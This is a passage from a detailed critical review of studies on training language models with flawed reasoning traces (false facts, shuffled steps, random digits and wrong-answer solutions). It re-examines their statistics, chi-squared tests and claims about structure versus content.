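A model trained on false traces should write false traces, and on bAbI both models did, never retrieving the right facts. On CoTemp, however, Qwen still retrieved the right fact in 56.9% of cases after training on false facts, compared with 79.0% after training on correct ones. The difference was only about six points for the small Llama (73.6% compared with 79.4%) and the large Llama (75.5% compared with 81.2%).

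The right fact contains the answer. The small Llama retrieved the right fact in 73.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 45.6%, so based on these totals alone, all its right answers could have followed a trace that contained the answer. Qwen's rate of right answers was seven percentage points higher than its rate of right facts, so it must sometimes have answered correctly after a wrong fact. The totals don't show whether this happened in 7% of cases or 40%.

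These models retrieved the right fact surprisingly often, given that they had seen only wrong ones in training. Even more surprisingly, on MARCO, Qwen retrieved the right passage more often after training on false traces (52.5% of cases) than after training on correct ones (40.6%), as did the small Llama (43.9% and 21.4%). The scoring may have accepted partial matches. The sentences in a CoTemp passage are all about one person and share many words, so a lenient rule could count a wrong fact as right. Alternatively, some of the "wrong" passages in MARCO's training data may have been relevant. Bhambri and colleagues don't explain how they matched facts, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

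The classification step gives a clearer result. On CoTemp, the small models named the right relation only about a fifth of the time after training on false traces, compared with 47.1% (Qwen) and 39.1% (Llama) after training on correct traces. The models did learn to write wrong labels, but a wrong label does little harm if the right fact comes next, because that fact contains the answer.

### The 28% figure

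The paper's best-known number is in its abstract, where Bhambri and colleagues write that correct traces "led to correct solutions only for 28% test-set problems". This is the share of all test problems that had both a correct trace and a correct answer. On their project page, they write that correct traces led to correct solutions "only 28% of the time", which sounds like a share of correct traces instead, and would mean that a correct trace usually precedes a wrong answer.

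The difference is easiest to see on bAbI. Qwen, trained on correct traces, produced both a valid trace and a correct answer on 22.6% of the 376 test problems. The rate is low because it wrote only 89 valid traces. It answered 85 of those 89 problems correctly.

The table extends this to both small models on MARCO and bAbI, after training on correct traces. The counts are calculated from the paper's accuracies and other percentages, with one correction. The paper gives 94.76% as the share of the small Llama's MARCO samples in which a valid trace preceded a wrong answer. This can't be a share of all samples, because the model answered 33.7% of them correctly. It exactly matches the share of valid traces that preceded a wrong answer (181 out of 191), and the equivalent figures for Qwen and for bAbI also match as shares of valid traces.

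| Dataset and model | Valid trace, right answer | Valid trace, wrong answer | Invalid trace, right answer | Invalid trace, wrong answer | Accuracy after a valid trace | Accuracy after an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 25 | 338 | 238 | 399 | 7% | 37% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 181 | 327 | 482 | 5% | 40% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 85 | 4 | 270 | 17 | 96% | 94% |
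| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 86 | 5 | 269 | 16 | 95% | 94% |

The CoTemp figures allow only estimates. Qwen's accuracy was 57% after a valid trace and roughly 49% after an invalid one. The small Llama's accuracy was 48% after a valid trace and roughly 36% after an invalid one.

Accuracy after a valid trace ranged from 5% to 96%, depending mainly on the dataset, and was never near 28%. The 28% figure most likely comes from Qwen on CoTemp, calculated as a share of all problems. Qwen named the right relation 47.1% of the time, so at most 47.1% of its traces were valid, and 57% of 47.1% is about 27%. If that is the source, the figure is low largely because fewer than half of the traces were valid.

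The table supports the claim that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace. On bAbI, about three quarters of the correct answers followed an invalid trace, so checking only the answers would have missed these errors.

MARCO is the strangest case, because both models did far better after invalid traces. Finding the right passage is unlikely to make a model worse at answering, so the pattern may come from differences between kinds of question. MARCO mixes requests for a description with requests for a number, a place, a person or some other entity. If the models found the right passage mostly for questions with long answers that are hard to match, valid traces would coincide with wrong answers even if neither affected the other. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break these counts down by question type.

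### The test of independence

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a two-by-two table with the counts one would expect if trace validity and answer accuracy were unrelated:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over the four cells. If validity and accuracy were unrelated, a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time, so researchers conventionally take such a value as evidence of a relation. For the models trained on false traces, the values were 0.34 and 2.93. The paper concludes from this that "the null hypothesis is correct", meaning that validity and accuracy are independent.

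A chi-squared test can't establish that. A value below the threshold means the data are compatible with independence, but they may be equally compatible with a moderate relation. If there were no relation, a value of 2.93 or more would occur about 9% of the time, so this result doesn't strongly support independence.

The test was also unlikely to find a link in these models. The researchers don't name the dataset, but if it was CoTemp, about 80% of the traces had a wrong relation, which made them invalid regardless of the later steps. Many of these traces would still have contained the right fact, which includes the answer. A test of the retrieval step alone would have been more informative.

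On the project page, Bhambri and colleagues make a broader claim, describing trace correctness and answer accuracy as statistically independent without restricting this to models trained on false traces. The MARCO counts contradict the claim for models trained on correct traces. If validity and accuracy were unrelated, Qwen should have produced about 95 valid traces with right answers (363 × 263 / 1,000), but it produced 25. The same chi-squared test gives about 111 for Qwen and 86 for the small Llama, and in both models valid traces were less likely than invalid ones to come with right answers. On bAbI the test gives values below 0.3, but each model got only 21 answers wrong, so the test could detect very little.

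Even if a sound test showed that models trained on false traces answer independently of them, the finding may not apply to models trained on correct traces. The fact in a false trace never supported the answer in the training data, so training favored learning to answer without it. Because training on correct traces doesn't create that pressure, only changing those models' traces would show whether they use them.

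## Competition mathematics: wrong numbers against shuffled steps

The false steps that Bhambri and colleagues used were only a sentence or two long, and even true steps rarely improved on answer-only training. Competition mathematics is a better test because training on long, correct traces raises accuracy there by about ten points, a gain that flawed traces could reduce. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on one set of correct traces and 17 flawed sets. They concluded that the order and coherence of the steps matter much more than whether the numbers are right. Most of their scores support this, but the worst of the 17 sets was the one whose digits were all random, which suggests that content matters too.

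### How they damaged the traces

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. The training set was 4,618 of the teacher's responses to hard mathematics problems, all with correct final answers. Each response begins with a reasoning trace, which contains the exploration, checking and backtracking, followed by a tidy written solution that goes through the derivation again and ends with the answer.

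Li and colleagues changed the content by randomising some or all of the digits. In other versions, they used a small OpenAI model to find sentences with phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Let me check", and removed a fifth, half or all of those sentences. They also trained on about 4,600 responses in which the teacher got the answer wrong. This was necessarily a different set of responses, and some may come from harder problems.

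To change the structure, the researchers first used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to divide the traces into steps. It placed a boundary at each point of backtracking, self-checking, reflection or other break in the line of thought, so a "step" is a whole passage and may contain many calculations. They then shuffled, deleted or replaced some or all of these steps, drawing the replacements at random from correct traces for other problems. A fully replaced trace is a jumble of passages from different solutions, whereas each swapped trace in the maze experiments recorded one coherent search.

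None of the structural changes altered the written solution. Even the model with fully replaced traces therefore trained on thousands of correct derivations, each preceded by pages of irrelevant text.

### What each kind of damage cost

The researchers averaged accuracy over four tests: AIME 2024; AMC 2023, another American school competition; MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems; and OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems.

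Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7% for the untuned model, but its four scores (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2%. The 56.7% is almost certainly a slip, because they use 54.2% elsewhere in the paper and the other averages in the same table are correct. The discrepancy affects every retained gain, so this report's table gives both versions. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Retained gain, from 56.7 | Retained gain, from 54.2 |
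|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 56.7 as published, 54.2 recalculated | 0 | 0 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67 | 73 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 55 | 64 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | below −400 | below −400 |
| All keyword sentences removed | 63.0 | 66 | 72 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −6 | 16 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −75 | −38 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 | −127 | −79 |

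The paper's abstract reports "only 3.2% lower accuracy" with wrong answers than with correct traces. The drop is small relative to a score of 66.3%, but it is a third of the 9.6 points that correct traces gained over the published baseline, and about a quarter of their gain over the corrected baseline.

Shuffling all the steps removed all or nearly all of the gain, depending on the baseline. Deleting or replacing all the steps left the model worse than before training.

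### How much could be chance

The model trained on wrong answers scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, ten points below the model trained on correct traces. That difference is only three problems. AIME makes up a quarter of the average, so each problem moves the average by 0.8 points, and these three account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between the two models' averages.

The paper's introduction also relies on AIME, where randomising half the digits lowered the score by 3.3 points (one problem) and shuffling two thirds of the steps lowered it by 13.3 points (four problems).

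Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs. Accuracy was 62.3% after they removed a fifth of the keyword sentences, 65.9% after half and 63.0% after all of them. Removing fewer sentences is unlikely to do more harm, so differences of three or four points may well be noise. Elsewhere in the paper, full fine-tuning on 17,000 correct responses from QwQ, some of them to programming problems, gave an average of 62.0% on the same four tests, which is no better than the model trained with 70% random digits.

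So the milder content changes may have done no harm, and their retained gains are only rough estimates. The harm from heavy structural changes is much harder to attribute to chance, because it also appears on the larger tests. On OlympiadBench, training on correct traces raised accuracy from 47.6% to 58.5%. Training on wrong answers retained 78% of this gain and training on 70% random digits retained 66%, while full shuffling retained only 14%. Full deletion and full replacement lowered accuracy to 45.4% and 41.1%, respectively.

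The amount of damage matters as much as the kind. The models averaged 62.3% with a third of the steps shuffled or deleted and 63.7% with a third replaced, about the same as with wrong answers or 70% random digits. The difference appeared when two thirds of the steps were affected, and accuracy fell to 57.2% with shuffling, 53.5% with deletion and 52.0% with replacement. At 100%, the order reversed, and random digits did far more damage than anything else. Two thirds of the digits and two thirds of the steps are not equal amounts of damage, so the experiments can't show in general that one kind is worse.

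### How the damaged models write

Over 92% of responses from the models trained on shuffled traces open with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there is nothing yet to reconsider. The models seem to have copied this pattern faithfully from their training data. The researchers placed most step boundaries just before a passage of backtracking or checking, so most steps after the first begin with such a phrase. If a trace's twelve steps are shuffled at random, one of the later steps will come first 11 times in 12, or about 92% of the time.

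These models also refer to earlier calculations and cases that they never wrote. The models trained on replaced steps do the same, for example by introducing a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Each passage reads well by itself but doesn't continue from the one before.

The table gives the average number of tokens per response.

| Training data | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
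| Correct traces | 3,551 | 4,838 | 7,234 | 13,088 |
| All steps shuffled | 5,613 | 8,661 | 12,167 | 18,054 |
| All steps deleted | 482 | 609 | 595 | 620 |
| All steps replaced | 5,383 | 5,137 | 5,407 | 5,304 |

The model trained on fully shuffled traces gave longer responses than the model trained on correct traces on every test, and it used more of the keywords (210 per response on AIME, against 143). So long responses full of "Wait" and "Alternatively" are not enough for high accuracy. Together with the keyword-removal result, this is good evidence that the keywords themselves contribute little to accuracy.

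Deletion is harder to interpret because it also made responses much shorter, which Li and colleagues acknowledge could explain some of the lost accuracy. Another of their experiments suggests that the shorter length explains much of the loss. When they trained the same student on short solutions from a public dataset, with no shuffling or deletion, its average over the four tests fell to 43.8%. The 49.5% for full deletion may therefore have little to do with broken structure.

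The replaced traces kept roughly their original length, which makes them a fairer test. The model trained on fully replaced traces wrote about 5,300 tokens for every test, easy or hard, while the model trained on correct traces wrote almost four times as much for AIME as for MATH-500. The first model seems to have learned that the trace is unrelated to the question. Its accuracy was also five points lower than with no trace, whereas the small maze models did better with swapped traces than with none, perhaps because they had no existing skill to disrupt.

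### Why 70% random digits did so little harm

Suppose the procedure randomises 70% of the digits by picking them independently and replacing each with a random digit, which matches the original one time in ten. Each digit then stays correct 37% of the time, and all six digits in 36 − 20 = 16 stay correct about one time in 400. Almost every calculation with more than a couple of digits would be false, yet the student averaged 62.0%.

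However, the right digit would still be the most common one in each position, appearing 37% of the time, while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, so wherever the model can work out the right digit from the question or the surrounding text, it should learn to make that digit the most probable. If the selection rule favours probable tokens, the model will then usually write the right digit, despite the errors in its training data. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so there is no right digit to learn.

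This would explain why accuracy barely changed with up to 70% random digits and then collapsed. A model trained on 70% random digits may still have written mostly correct numbers. If so, the experiment shows that a capable student model can recover the content from noise, not that the content is unimportant. This remains a conjecture because Li and colleagues don't report how many of the numbers in that model's own traces were right.

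The score may have collapsed to 2.7% because the model learned to give random answers. The researchers state that the structural changes left the written solutions intact, but they don't state whether the random digits did. It seems likely that the solutions were randomized too, because the model scored only 5.4% on MATH-500, compared with 77.0% for the model trained on fully replaced traces followed by correct solutions. If so, the 2.7% would be poor evidence about traces, and the result for 70% random digits would be more impressive, since most of the final answers in that training set would also have been wrong.

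### What "structure" means

The February 2025 preprint is subtitled "Structure, not content, is what matters!" By structure, Li and colleagues mean reflection, self-checking and backtracking across several steps that form a coherent whole. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) describe structure more concretely in *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*. They found four parts in the traces of both QwQ and DeepSeek-R1: a restatement of the problem, a search through possible approaches, a check of the result, and the final answer.

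Shuffling keeps all of these passages but still removes most of the benefit. It breaks the dependence of each step on earlier ones. In the bakery example, shuffling puts "Selling 20 leaves 36 − 20 = 16" before "3 × 12 = 36". Both statements are still true, but a model that learns to write in this order needs the number 36 before it has written the calculation, so it has to work it out silently or guess. Training on long shuffled traces gives the model thousands of examples of results stated before they are derived.

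The value 36 is a fact about the problem, and so is its origin in 3 × 12. The order of the steps conveys that origin, so it can't be fully separated from the content. In their discussion, the researchers attribute the harm to a loss of logical consistency between steps, which describes their results better than the subtitle does.

The drop in accuracy from shuffling may have a simpler explanation. A model that opens with "Wait" usually skips the passage that restates the problem and sets up the notation, and this alone might lower accuracy a lot. Training on traces with the opening step in place and the rest shuffled would have tested this.

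Two other findings support the researchers' view that the student learned a way of working more than new mathematics. LoRA fine-tuning, which changed less than 5% of the parameters, did as well as full fine-tuning, although earlier studies had found LoRA much weaker at teaching new knowledge. The researchers also drew up to 128 answers per OlympiadBench problem from untuned models and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Fine-tuning on long traces improved results about as much as allowing the untuned models 2 to 16 attempts. The untuned models could apparently already solve these problems, but not reliably.

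This helps explain why wrong numbers did little harm, since the student didn't need to learn arithmetic from the traces. But the researchers tested damaged traces on only one student, which solved 84.8% of MATH-500 before any training. A weaker student might not be able to ignore so many errors.

### The conference version

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) dropped the preprint's subtitle when they revised the paper for the EMNLP conference in November as *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They also removed the abstract's claim that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. In the conclusion, they changed their description of structure from "the key" to learning to "a key". They added a section on limitations, where they note that the work covers only supervised fine-tuning and mostly small datasets. They also disclose that they trained each model only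 once.

The conference version replaces the table of results with a chart that stops at 70% damage, which leaves out the model with all digits random. It also drops the sentence about the 2.7% average. This is not necessarily an attempt to hide the collapse, because the chart also leaves out full shuffling and full replacement, which were the researchers' best evidence. But someone who read only the conference version would not learn that random digits can destroy performance. Its list of contributions still describes structure as critical "rather than the content of individual reasoning steps".

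### Later experiments on order and dependence

If the dependence between steps is what matters, deleting steps should do the most harm in traces where later steps rely heavily on earlier ones. A different group, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), came close to testing this in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected correct traces for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss traces tend to follow one line of deduction, while the R1 traces keep branching into alternatives, many of which add nothing to the solution.

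The researchers deleted between 10% and 30% of the steps at random and trained students on the rest. Students of gpt-oss lost a lot of accuracy, while students of R1 lost very little and improved on some tests. This fits the explanation that deletion does harm by removing results that later steps need. It may also explain why deleting a third of QwQ's steps lowered scores by only four points, if QwQ's traces are as repetitive as R1's.

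The same study casts doubt on another claim by Li, Cao and colleagues, that students need examples of dead ends and backtracking. With complete traces, students of gpt-oss beat students of R1 for all four base models, by about five points for three of them and by 21 for Llama-3.1-8B. When Li, Xi and colleagues removed the R1 traces that branched most often, students trained on the rest scored an average of 3.6 points higher across five tests. Traces with backtracking may be better training data than short solutions, but beyond some point more backtracking seems to make them worse.

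Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested a milder reordering in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. They wanted to give customers readable traces that competitors could not easily use for training. Their method moves each intermediate conclusion in front of its derivation and removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.2% when trained on the original traces and 46.9% when trained on the rewritten ones.

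The effect is in the same direction as the shuffling result, but it amounts to only about two problems out of 30. If the untuned student would have scored close to the 16.7% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, about four fifths of the gain remained. Ding and colleagues made both changes together, so the 46.9% doesn't show how much of the loss came from the reordering. They argue that self-talk has a large influence on training because those words are hard for the student to predict. That is difficult to reconcile with the small effect of removing keywords from QwQ's traces, unless the reordering caused most of the loss.

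Experiments with compressed traces give weaker evidence on the same point. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that shortened traces were better training data if they kept the original sequence of steps. Methods that merged steps lost accuracy sooner as compression increased, and rewriting the whole solution to a new template gave erratic results. But merging steps can also remove information that the student can't reconstruct, so the change in structure may not have caused the loss.

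An experiment without any training seems at first to contradict all this. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, let three models finish their traces, shuffled the lines, and then made the models answer at once by starting the sentence "Thus, the answer is" for them. On AIME 2025, with ten traces for each of the 30 problems, shuffling cost at most 0.4 points. (The paper's claim of a loss below 0.5 points in all three subjects is wrong for programming, where its own results show losses of about 2 to 10 points.)

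The finished trace usually contained the answer, but copying it can't be the whole explanation for the scores. When Chen and colleagues masked the answer wherever it appeared, one model still scored 73.3%, and also shuffling the lines lowered its score only to 71.3%. Masking every digit lowered the score to zero.

The two findings are compatible because reading a trace and writing one are different tasks. A model reading a finished trace can use its results in any order, but a model writing one has only the question and what it has written so far. A student trained on shuffled steps writes its own steps out of order, so it completes some steps before writing the results they depend on.

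Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) also support the claim about structure. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, they propose that distillation mainly teaches a student how to organise what it already knows. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on traces for 444 problems that the model had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved on other problems almost as much as when it trained on 3,000 random ones. With the total amount of data held roughly constant, training on 500 problems with many traces each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with a few each.

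These students can't have learned much new mathematics from problems they could already solve, so the improvement probably came from how the traces were written. Yu and colleagues also report that training on traces with wrong answers retained 94.7% of the gain on mathematics tests, well above the 67% to 73% retained with QwQ's wrong answers. But they did not shuffle, delete or replace any steps, so they tested whether content is dispensable but not whether structure is essential.

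## Traces that end in a wrong answer

Researchers introduced most of the flaws in the earlier experiments deliberately, but teacher models also make mistakes of their own. Dataset builders usually discard any trace whose final answer is wrong. *ReThinker* (2026), a system for scientific questions, discards such traces so that the student doesn't pick up faulty reasoning. This worry seems exaggerated. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained only on traces with wrong answers, about 70% of the gain remained. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that small models could learn more from a machine's failed solutions than from correct solutions written by people. But the machine's correct solutions usually worked better still, and several studies that favour failed traces compared them with correct traces from problems of different difficulty.

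### Failed machine solutions against correct human ones

Chandra and colleagues had Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT attempt each training problem 64 times and sorted the attempts by final answer. Where they could, they kept one correct and one wrong attempt per problem. They then fine-tuned three smaller models separately on the correct-answer traces, the wrong-answer traces and the human-written solutions that come with the datasets.

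The tests were MATH-500; GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; and Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions. The table gives the highest accuracy each model reached during training, in per cent. "Four examples" is the untuned model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Test and student | Untuned | Four examples | Human traces | Wrong-answer traces | Correct-answer traces |
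|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 6 | none | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 16 | none | 21 | 38 |
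| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 9 | none | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong-answer traces beat training on human-written ones in all four comparisons with Gemma and Llama. Gemma's lead on MATH-500 was the smallest, but it held up over five training runs (18.3% against 16.2% on average) and in all six tested combinations of batch size and learning rate.

The human solutions were a weak baseline, though. In three of those four comparisons, training on them did no better than putting four examples in the prompt. For Qwen, which was already good at mathematics, the human solutions were the best training data on MATH-500. Reporting each model's best score also favors models whose accuracy fluctuates during training. Llama's average score on MATH-500 was 15% with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions, whereas the table ranks the wrong-answer traces higher.

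Comparing right and wrong traces from the same teacher is a fairer test of whether correctness matters. Over the five runs on MATH-500, Gemma averaged 22.3% with correct-answer traces, four points more than with wrong-answer ones. On Countdown, every student scored roughly twice as high with correct-answer traces. The two were level only on GSM8K, where the wrong-answer traces probably had the advantage of covering harder problems. They came from the 594 problems for which the researchers had a failed attempt, while the correct-answer traces were a random sample.

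Chandra and colleagues did not train a model on answers alone, so the share of the gain that wrong-answer traces retain has to be measured from a weaker baseline. For Gemma on MATH-500, training on these traces kept 64% of the gain when measured from the untuned model, but 33% when measured from a prompt with four examples.

The study also included a programming test, in which failed programs made better training data than human-written ones for all three student models, and correct programs were better still. But these examples contained no reasoning traces, because the prompt required code without comments or explanations.

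### Text that the student might have written

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness of human solutions. One is that machine-written text is closer to what the student model would produce, and so easier to learn from. They measure closeness by the loss at the start of training, with a lower loss meaning closer text. For Gemma-2-2B, this loss was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on correct-answer traces and 0.58 on wrong-answer traces.

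To test this, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma rewrite the human solutions in its own style while following the same logical steps. Training on the rewrites instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter student and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter student. The larger student's 37% was also above the 34% it reached with correct machine traces. If the rewriting preserved the mathematics, the wording of a solution must affect how well a student learns from it.

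It is less clear that the rewriting improved closeness. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873. That is a drop in loss of 0.03, compared with a gap of 0.29 between human and machine traces. (The two measurements can't be directly comparable, because a loss of 0.86 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.4.) The rewriting may have helped in other ways. In the example that the paper prints, the new version includes the formula for the area of a circle and the closing "Final Answer" sentence that the test prompt requires, both of which are missing from the human original.

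Llama showed no clear advantage from training on its own traces instead of Gemma's, as it should have if closeness were decisive. On MATH-500, it reached 23% with its own correct-answer traces and 22% with Gemma's, and 20% with its own wrong-answer traces and 23% with Gemma's. However, Llama's own correct-answer set covered fewer problems.

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for shortening the traces of existing reasoning models, reports stronger evidence that training works better on traces close to the model's own. A model trained on its own traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on a Harvard-MIT math competition, while training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave 43.3% and 26.7%. But each test has only 30 problems, and training on another set of outside traces gave 46.6% and 50.0%, only slightly below the scores from the model's own traces.

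### One slip in ten steps

The other explanation is that a trace that ends in a wrong answer is still mostly right. Suppose a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls and 4 trays of 15 buns, and has 16 rolls and 15 buns left at closing time. Rolls sell for $2 and buns for $3. She buys 5 bags of flour at $8 each and pays $25 in rent. Her profit is $110, but this trace contains a mistake at step nine.

| Step | Trace | Is the equation true? | Is the result right for this problem? |
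|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rolls baked: 3 × 12 = 36 | yes | yes |
| 2 | Rolls sold: 36 − 16 = 20 | yes | yes |
| 3 | Money from rolls: 20 × 2 = 40 | yes | yes |
| 4 | Buns baked: 4 × 15 = 60 | yes | yes |
| 5 | Buns sold: 60 − 15 = 45 | yes | yes |
| 6 | Money from buns: 45 × 3 = 135 | yes | yes |
| 7 | Total takings: 40 + 135 = 175 | yes | yes |
| 8 | Cost of flour: 5 × 8 = 40 | yes | yes |
| 9 | Left after flour: 175 − 40 = 125 | no | no |
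| 10 | Left after rent: 125 − 25 = 100 | yes | no |

A filter that checks final answers would discard this whole trace, although nine of its ten equations are true and its plan is sound. Even step ten teaches the student to subtract correctly from the number it has just written. Three of the trace's 61 digits differ from those in a correct solution, but only one, the 2 in step nine's 125, is wrong given what precedes it. The final answer also follows from the trace, unlike in the traces where Bhambri and colleagues put right answers after false steps.

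Real wrong-answer traces often contain mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten from each of two teachers and judged that 13 of the 20 had only minor problems. Of 20 correct-answer traces, six relied on bad reasoning. One problem was to count the four-course programmes a student can choose from six courses if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. One trace reached the correct answer, nine, by counting the programmes with both mathematics courses three times and missing all the others. Another split the problem into the right cases but reached the wrong answer, 15, by miscounting the ways to pick two courses from three. A filter based on the final answer would keep only the first trace, even though a student would learn more about counting from the second.

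*Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) offers similar evidence. It estimated how likely a small reasoning model was to answer correctly if stopped at various points in a response that had ended in a wrong answer. In a fair number of these responses, there was a point at which the right answer was likely.

Mistakes can also come earlier than step nine. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) sorts 601 traces with wrong answers by type of error and reports that early errors typically carry through to the end. The effect depends on the error. If the baker's trace had the slip at step two, nine equations could still be true, though with different numbers. If step one were based on a misreading of the question, all the later steps would answer a different question. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer in which models tolerated many isolated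 miscalculations in training data but few errors that spoiled all the later steps.

### Traces that are wrong throughout

Chandra and colleagues then tested how much error a student model can tolerate. They had the larger Gemma write solutions in which every step used invented formulas. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 lemons instead of 3. The researchers mixed such traces with ones that reach the correct answer and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture.

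| Share of traces wrong throughout | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

When trained only on invented mathematics, the student did worse than with no training (12%). The starting loss barely changed, so by the researchers' measure the nonsense was about as close to the student's writing as the correct solutions were. Closeness may make good content easier to learn, but it can't make up for bad content.

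The ordinary wrong-answer traces gave 19%, between the top two rows. By linear interpolation between those rows, a set of only wrong-answer traces did about as much harm as a set in which a fifth of the traces were nonsense. This supports the idea that failed traces are mostly sound, but it isn't a direct test, because the researchers varied the number of bad traces, not the number of bad steps within each trace.

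This is consistent with the results for the small maze models, whose irrelevant searches were always paired with the correct plan. Here the answers are wrong too, so a student trained only on nonsense has no correct reasoning or answers to learn from.

### What a filter throws away

A teacher model fails most often on hard problems, so a filter that removes its wrong answers also removes hard problems. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *OpenCodeReasoning*, where they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competitive programming problems, after checking the solutions with unit tests. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

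| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Models trained on failed programs scored five points higher on LiveCodeBench than models trained on the same number of working ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed programs came from harder questions, and they decided that a variety of questions mattered more than correct solutions. That is sensible for building a dataset, but the experiment doesn't show that training on a wrong solution works better than training on a right one to the same question.

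The other comparison in *Hint Tuning* has a similar problem. Training on all 1,000 traces beat training on only the 421 with correct answers, by two problems on AIME 2025 and six on the Harvard-MIT competition. Fan and colleagues conclude that the process matters more than the outcome, but filtering out the wrong answers also removed more than half of the data, including a disproportionate share of the long traces on difficult problems.

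*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for training on wrong answers. The researchers trained five student models on equal-sized sets of either correct-answer or wrong-answer traces from Qwen3-8B. After training on mathematics, neither kind of trace gave consistently higher scores on mathematics tests. On general reasoning tests, all five students scored 10 to 15 points higher with wrong-answer traces. Tian and colleagues argue that wrong-answer traces are more varied than correct-answer ones, which keeps a student from overfitting to a few solution templates.

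Their own breakdown of the errors suggests another reading. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro labelled each wrong-answer trace, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces under "Evaluation System", against 195 under logical errors and 27 under calculation. If that label means the marking was at fault, most of these traces weren't wrong. Students trained on correct and wrong answers together also scored within a point of those trained on wrong answers alone, so the odd result is the low score of students trained only on correct answers. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66% to 42% after training on correct mathematics traces. Forgetting seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, and the model may have stopped answering in the required format.

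When the training questions came from MMLU, logical errors made up nearly half of the failures, and the advantage of training on wrong-answer traces shrank to an average of one or two points on unfamiliar tests. On the general reasoning tests, four of the five student models scored two to five points higher when trained on correct-answer traces.

### When filtering by final answer still pays

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained on 31,600 examples in every experiment, so filtering did not shrink the training set. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement. Filtering may therefore not be worth the effort in a large, mixed collection of long traces.

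Filtering out traces with wrong answers helps on tasks where a near miss has little value. In Countdown, a failed attempt may contain correct arithmetic, but it never shows the combination that reaches the target. Filtering also helped in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning about short passages and then tested it for social bias. Training on only the correct traces gave the best results in every category, the full set came next, and training on only the incorrect traces did worst.

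The value of filtering also depends on the developer's goal. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) compared training on filtered and unfiltered solutions to programming tasks. On all three benchmarks, filtering raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed. It made little difference to the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, which is the relevant measure when a program can test the attempts and select one that works.

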